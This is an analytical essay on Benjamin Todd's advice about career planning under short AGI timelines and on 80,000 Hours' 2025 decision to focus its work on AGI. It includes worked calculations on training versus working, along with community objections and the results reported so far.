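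The backup may also fail when people most need it, because if AI progress stalled, both funding for AI safety and the well-paid industry jobs that Todd describes as a fallback could shrink. Being able to switch back also doesn't recover the good that someone could have done elsewhere in those five years, which matters if their work on AI turns out to have been useless or harmful. Todd accepts that it's unusually hard to judge whether work on AI is useful or harmful, and he doesn't think everyone should do it.

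Todd still advises people who work on things other than AGI. In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, Todd (2025) argued that AI lowers the value of the skills it has but raises the value of those it lacks. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours still had profiles on global priorities research and building effective altruism.

### Is a year of training worth it?

Todd thought more training could still be worthwhile even if AGI arrived in three to five years. He expected unusually good opportunities to continue for another one to ten years after that, while companies and governments put AGI to use, so he thought people should plan for a period of 4 to 15 years. Over that period, he considered a year spent becoming 30% more productive "probably a good deal".

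Suppose someone has T years left in which to make a difference, produces nothing during the training year, and counts every year equally. Working straight away gives T years of output. Training first gives 1.3(T − 1). Training wins if

1.3(T − 1) > T, which means T > 1.3 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 4.3 years.

The claim therefore narrowly fails at the bottom of Todd's range. The current guide chapter uses a five-year period, which is long enough for the claim to hold. In the table, one unit of output is what the person would achieve in the first year without training.

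| Years left | Weight on each year | Work now | Train first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Equal | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 5 | Equal | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 15 | Equal | 15.0 | 18.2 |
| 4 | Last year counts double | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 15 | Each year counts 25% less than the one before | 3.9 | 3.8 |

If every year counts equally, someone unsure whether they have 4 years or 15 should train, because they would lose 0.1 in the short case and gain 3.2 in the long one. The case for training is stronger if later years matter more, and Todd expects the most important moments to come when companies first deploy systems powerful enough to lock in certain futures. If that makes the last of four years count double, training is the better choice even in the short case.

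The weights could also fall over time, because returns diminish as a field grows. The AI safety field more than tripled between 2023 and 2026 by 80,000 Hours' counts, although these don't cover quite the same work. If returns are logarithmic, that growth alone would cut the value of an extra person by about a third each year. If the weights fall by more than about 23% a year, the training year is never worth taking, however long the period. The main uncertainty in the calculation, which Todd's 30% example leaves out, is whether this decline outweighs the growing importance of the work as advanced AI gets closer.

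The size of the gain also matters. Todd measures the 30% gain against what the person would otherwise have become, so the training has to beat what they would have learned in a year at work. To show that such gains are possible, he points out that college graduates earn around 50% more than high school graduates. Some of that gap probably reflects who goes to college. If college did account for the full 50%, a student with one year left should finish if they have more than three years in which to make a difference. Someone about to start a four-year degree would need more than 12.

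For many people the choice is easier than this, because a good job in the field brings both impact and career capital. Todd recommends taking one where possible. The calculation matters mainly for people who can't yet get such a job. They give up less by training, since they would have achieved less in that year.

### Which timeline to plan for

In the May 2026 interview, Todd told 80,000 Hours that he found it useful to think about three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and more general AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the middle one, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay automating AI research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods reach their limits and progress levels off, potentially for several decades.

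As Qureshi (2026) summarises the interview, not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline to AGI. Some people argue that everyone should, because the world would be least prepared for that scenario, so each person's work would count for more, and anyone who turned out to be wrong could change plans later. Todd's counterexample is a student who has just started college and might not graduate before AGI arrives. After ten years of working their way up in government, the same person might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much.

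Todd argued that a person's ability to help rises over time, while the leverage of work on AI falls as the field becomes less neglected. He said the best year for someone's impact is where these two curves cross, which for most people means planning for a scenario slightly later than the fastest one.

The conclusion may be right, but impact is ability multiplied by leverage, so it peaks where the product is highest, which isn't necessarily where the two curves cross. Suppose ability starts at 2 and rises by 1 a year, while leverage starts at 10 and falls by 1 a year. The curves cross in year four, when both are 6, and the product also peaks then, at 36. If leverage is instead measured in units half as large, it starts at 20 and falls by 2 a year. The curves then cross in year six, but the product still peaks in year four. Ability and leverage have no natural common unit, so the choice of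 units can put the crossing point almost anywhere.

A better rule is to keep building ability as long as it grows faster, in percentage terms, than leverage falls. Tenfold growth over ten years is about 26% a year, so waiting is worthwhile unless leverage falls by more than about 21% a year. In the current guide, Todd estimates that people's output rises two- to fivefold as they advance, and that they take around 20 years to reach their peak. Growth in an ordinary career therefore averages only about 4% to 8% a year, although it is usually fastest between 25 and 35. This supports his advice that young people should plan for somewhat later scenarios and established people should concentrate on the earlier ones.

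The student might also finish too late. On the rough odds Todd gave later in 2026, transformative AI has about a 70% chance of arriving before 2036, when a ten-year plan started now would end. If the plan were worthless in all those cases, a tenfold gain in ability would still triple the student's expected impact in a typical year, provided that leverage hadn't fallen in the meantime. A threefold gain would give no advantage. The case for a long detour therefore depends on reaching an unusually influential position, and most people who aim for one won't reach it.

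## 80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AGI

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced a new strategy in the Effective Altruism Forum post *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The organisation would put its new effort into helping people make the transition to a world with AGI go well. The strategy concerned what its own staff should write, record and research, whereas Todd's advice allowed for people who would do more good outside AI.

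80,000 Hours gave three reasons for focusing on AGI. It thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought people could still influence AGI before laws and norms took shape, and that it had an opportunity to help more people do so.

It also set four goals for 2025. Staff would develop deeper views about the biggest risks from advanced AI, explain why and how people can help, and connect users with jobs in the field. They would also build a faster-moving internal culture with more automation.

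### The announcement and Todd's essays

The announcement came out in the same month as Todd's summary of his AGI guide, and a month before his essay on quitting your job to work on AI. 80,000 Hours cited sources other than Todd for the 2030 date: Metaculus forecasts, Epoch AI's analysis of the limits to scaling up AI, the views of people at leading AI companies, and a review of the arguments by Zershaaneh Qureshi of Convergence Analysis, who was about to join 80,000 Hours.

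A reader objected that Metaculus defined AGI too loosely. 80,000 Hours agreed that the Metaculus question was a mediocre proxy and said it had cited the question mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. It mostly used a definition from Google DeepMind internally.

In April, 80,000 Hours published a version of the announcement, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, on its own website. This version replaced the four sources with a link to a "new article". The article was probably Todd's *The Case for AGI by 2030*, because 80,000 Hours later listed an article making that case among its new content.

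Todd's essay therefore seems to have become the public argument for the decision, but it may not have caused it. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, wrote in the forum discussion that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the subject for more than a year. Todd may have influenced those conversations, or he and the staff may have reacted to the same evidence.

### What changed and what stayed

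80,000 Hours said that its values hadn't changed. It still aimed to do the most good for others, whichever problem that meant working on, and it still ranked AI first, as it had since 2016. It was now putting more of its effort into AI. These claims are consistent, since a closer deadline can be a reason to move effort even if values and rankings stay the same. But the decision also corrected an older mismatch. Only about 12 of the 38 main podcast episodes in 2024 focused on AI, which the podcast team thought was too few given the urgency it felt.

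The table compares the plans in the announcement and the staff's forum replies with what 80,000 Hours reported in its review of 2023 to mid-2025.

| Programme | Plan in March 2025 | Reported by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | New ones only if they help AGI go well | New AI section, with profiles on power grabs, AI misuse and gradual disempowerment |
| Podcast | About 80% of episodes on AI over two years | Hiring to release more AI episodes, possibly three a week |
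| Advising | Already favoured people interested in AI | A higher bar for applicants, with about 20% fewer calls; outreach to people who could soon help with AI safety |
| Job board | Roles outside AI stay, with a higher bar | AI roles more prominent; less time spent on global health, climate and animal welfare |

80,000 Hours kept its existing articles and recordings online, though it warned that it might promote those on other topics less. It also went ahead with plans to publish its career guide as a book, because the text was nearly ready and could reach more people. It almost stopped new research on careers unrelated to AI, and planned to do less to build the effective altruism community.

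The community organiser BiologyTranslated wrote in *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI* (2025) that roughly 80% of new "podcasts and content" would focus on AGI. The figure comes from a reply in the forum discussion by a podcast team member, who tentatively expected it for podcast releases only. 80,000 Hours expected all its new articles to relate to making AGI go well, but it defined this broadly. Staff were to judge work by how much it would help AI go better, not by how much it was about AI, so some work on pandemics could qualify.

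### From first place to nearly all new work

Ranking a problem first doesn't by itself justify giving it nearly all new work. Suppose each doubling of effort on a problem adds the same amount of good, as 80,000 Hours' old framework assumed. Call that amount *a* for AI and *b* for everything else. The best split of effort then gives AI a share of

a ÷ (a + b).

If doubling the work on AI does only slightly more good than doubling the work on everything else, AI ranks first but should get only about half the effort. An 80% share is right if doubling the work on AI does four times as much good.

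That formula covers all the effort in a field, and one organisation controls only part of that effort. If other groups already cover the remaining problems, 80,000 Hours should give AI more than the share the formula gives. A very small organisation should usually put everything into its best option, because its work barely changes how much good the next hour would do. But 80,000 Hours isn't small among groups that give this kind of career advice. In a 2024 survey of people in effective altruism, 59% named it as important to how they got involved. It therefore has more reason than most organisations to worry about work that nobody else will do.

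Staff time also has to be scarce. 80,000 Hours had about 37 full-time-equivalent staff and contractors in 2024 and said it lacked the writers and researchers to cover AI safety well. This shortage affects articles much more than the job board, because writing about nuclear weapons takes time away from writing about AI, whereas adding a nuclear security job barely slows the search for AI jobs. It therefore made sense to keep the job board broader than the articles. The organisation has since grown to 50 staff, but *80 000 hours is hiring a lot right now come join us* (Koehler, 2026) still described staff capacity as one of its biggest bottlenecks.

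The closing window is a reason to act now if early work on AI laws and norms is worth much more than later work. But it also makes some other work more urgent. A forum reader named Rocky pointed out that if transformative AI is five years away, experts on nuclear war and pandemics need to do their best work immediately, whether or not they accept the forecast. 80,000 Hours largely agreed and said such work was within its new focus if it reduced the dangers of a world with rapidly advancing AI.

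In his 2026 book, Todd puts engineered pandemics almost level with the two top AI problems, so it matters how broadly 80,000 Hours defines its focus on AGI. In its strategy from the same month, 80,000 Hours (2026) described problems from advanced AI as the most pressing "by a considerable margin", and included AI-enabled biological risks among them. The two rankings are consistent if most of the danger from engineered pandemics comes through AI. Otherwise, the book gives little reason to favour AI so heavily over pandemic work that doesn't involve AI.

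### Should the community have had a say?

BiologyTranslated complained that 80,000 Hours hadn't consulted the community or given it any public warning. Notice would have let other career advisers prepare and given organisers time to check the introductory courses that use 80,000 Hours' material. One commenter replied that notice would mainly have softened the shock, that wide consultation takes a lot of work, and that an independent organisation should do what it thinks best. Another thought the announcement only made official what had long been true, and preferred that 80,000 Hours be open about it.

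80,000 Hours' independence is a good reason for not giving others a vote on the decision, but a weaker reason for not giving them notice. It had discussed the issue for over a year and expected other groups to fill the gaps. It could have warned those groups publicly a few months earlier while starting its new AI work straight away. Bowerman apologised to one upset reader for not doing more to soften the hurt, but defended the decision.

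### Had 80,000 Hours stopped comparing problems?

Koehler denied that the decision meant 80,000 Hours considered cause prioritisation finished, as some critics had thought. Koehler argued that an organisation always needs a practical target that stands in for doing good, and that 80,000 Hours had replaced its previous target, career changes in general, with helping people make AGI go well. Staff still argued about which AI problems mattered most, and Bowerman had spent several weeks comparing AI-enabled coups, the welfare of digital minds and catastrophic misalignment.

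This shows that 80,000 Hours continued to prioritise within AI. But it does almost no research on other careers, so it will learn little about whether they deserve more attention compared with AI. If it changes its mind, it will more likely be because of news about AI or research by other people.

Zach, a forum reader who works full-time on AI, doubted that the comparison was settled enough for such a narrow focus. He said timelines had shortened, but the case that AGI is an existential risk hadn't clearly become stronger. He also thought that putting existential risk first requires longtermism, and possibly "fanatical" reasoning, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. Koehler replied that the risks were high enough to prioritise without fanaticism, though doing so might require some concern for future beings.

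Zach is right that an earlier date isn't in itself evidence of a greater risk. Koehler's reply on fanaticism is fairly convincing for anyone who accepts a risk of around 10%, which is far from tiny. But the chance that one more person or article prevents the catastrophe is much smaller, so the size of the risk alone isn't enough to rule out fanaticism.

### The usual audience and the other causes

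80,000 Hours had long attracted people who wanted to do good in general, and a site about AI might put many of them off. Romain, who managed the French translation of the career guide, discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours while looking for career advice. He was quite sure he would have skipped a site specifically about AI, yet AI later became the largest part of his donations. Zach cited a survey in which about 30% of people in effective altruism said they wouldn't have joined if it hadn't focused on their top cause.

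Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink, but some careers do far more good than others, so a smaller audience that moved into the right jobs could still achieve more. 80,000 Hours also hoped to attract older people whom its previous message hadn't reached. It considered a separate AI website, but Koehler leaned towards changing the existing one, partly because a new site would need time to build an audience.

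The total audience has grown since. By mid-2025, people had already spent more than twice as many hours with 80,000 Hours' content as in all of 2024, mostly because of video. The first long video on its new AI channel, about the *AI 2027* scenario, reached 5.1 million views. These figures are weak evidence on Romain's objection, because they don't show whether people like him still find 80,000 Hours or whether viewers change careers. 80,000 Hours suspected that its YouTube audience was less engaged. Website visits fell in 2025, but the organisation blamed a cut in marketing.

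An organiser of a University of Chicago group expected to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice, because many of them hadn't yet chosen a cause. 80,000 Hours recommended Probably Good, which advises on a range of causes, and Animal Advocacy Careers. Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, also saw these two as covering global health and animal welfare. A critic called the alternatives "minnows" compared with 80,000 Hours.

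The gap was probably widest in nuclear security and in biosecurity unrelated to AI, where 80,000 Hours could only suggest that somebody start a new organisation. Its website still lists career paths in both areas, though, and it updated its pandemics profile in May 2026.

### Results so far

In the September 2025 review, 80,000 Hours reported that the change had gone well internally and that staff seemed more energetic. It also said the review was more positive than it would otherwise have been, because it was short and challenges are harder to write about clearly.

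Headhunting gives the most direct evidence of impact. 80,000 Hours sends lists of possible candidates to hiring managers in AI safety and governance. In the first half of 2025, it counted 15 cases in which someone took a role that probably would have stayed empty without its search. But the programme had restarted in 2023, before the new strategy, so the result can't be credited entirely to that strategy.

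The gains from automation were less clear. Software had cut the human work on each search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes, and 80,000 Hours completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, more than double its previous record. By early 2026, according to its *Half-year update*, 80,000 Hours was moving effort back to searches by people with AI help, because it thought a few excellent searches were worth more than many good ones.

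80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations and found about 181 new placements from its job board. It didn't separate AI jobs from others in that total, so the figure can't show whether the narrower focus helped. Some employers received more weak applicants than in 2024.

### A later date for AGI, and what would reverse the decision

Forum users asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to a condition for returning to its broader work, such as AI investment falling below a set amount or models failing a chosen benchmark by 2030. In the announcement, the organisation had said it would look for signs that the plan was going wrong but would need fairly strong reasons to change course. Koehler accepted that its reputation might suffer if AI progressed slowly.

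80,000 Hours kept the phrase "AGI by 2030" in the website announcement through January 2026, then changed it to "within the next decade". It now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gave neither period more than a 50% chance. The total chance by 2035 could therefore be 50% (20% before 2030 and 30% after) or 85% (40% and 45%), for example. The change followed a wider shift in the second half of 2025, when forecasters moved their dates for AGI later, as Wiblin (2026) described in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*

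In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, however, Wiblin said the year's evidence had brought his own forecast forward by about a year. He found fully automated AI research plausible in 2028, but still saw a very real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. This was his personal view, not a new forecast from 80,000 Hours. The organisation's May strategy says AI that can do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks is likely by 2040. That date is deliberately cautious so that the document doesn't become outdated, and it doesn't represent the organisation's current timelines.

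80,000 Hours kept its focus on AI through these changes, which suggests that a delay of a few years won't reverse the decision. This is defensible, because laws and norms that take shape by 2033 still need work now, but a later date for AGI also leaves more time for other problems.

In the strategy, 80,000 Hours says it would change course if it no longer thought that making advanced AI go well was the most pressing problem. It gives no threshold for this, and the condition is too narrow. Even if AI remained the most pressing problem, there could be good reason to stop giving it nearly all new work, for instance if extra AI articles stopped leading people to take useful jobs or if nobody filled the gap in nuclear security.
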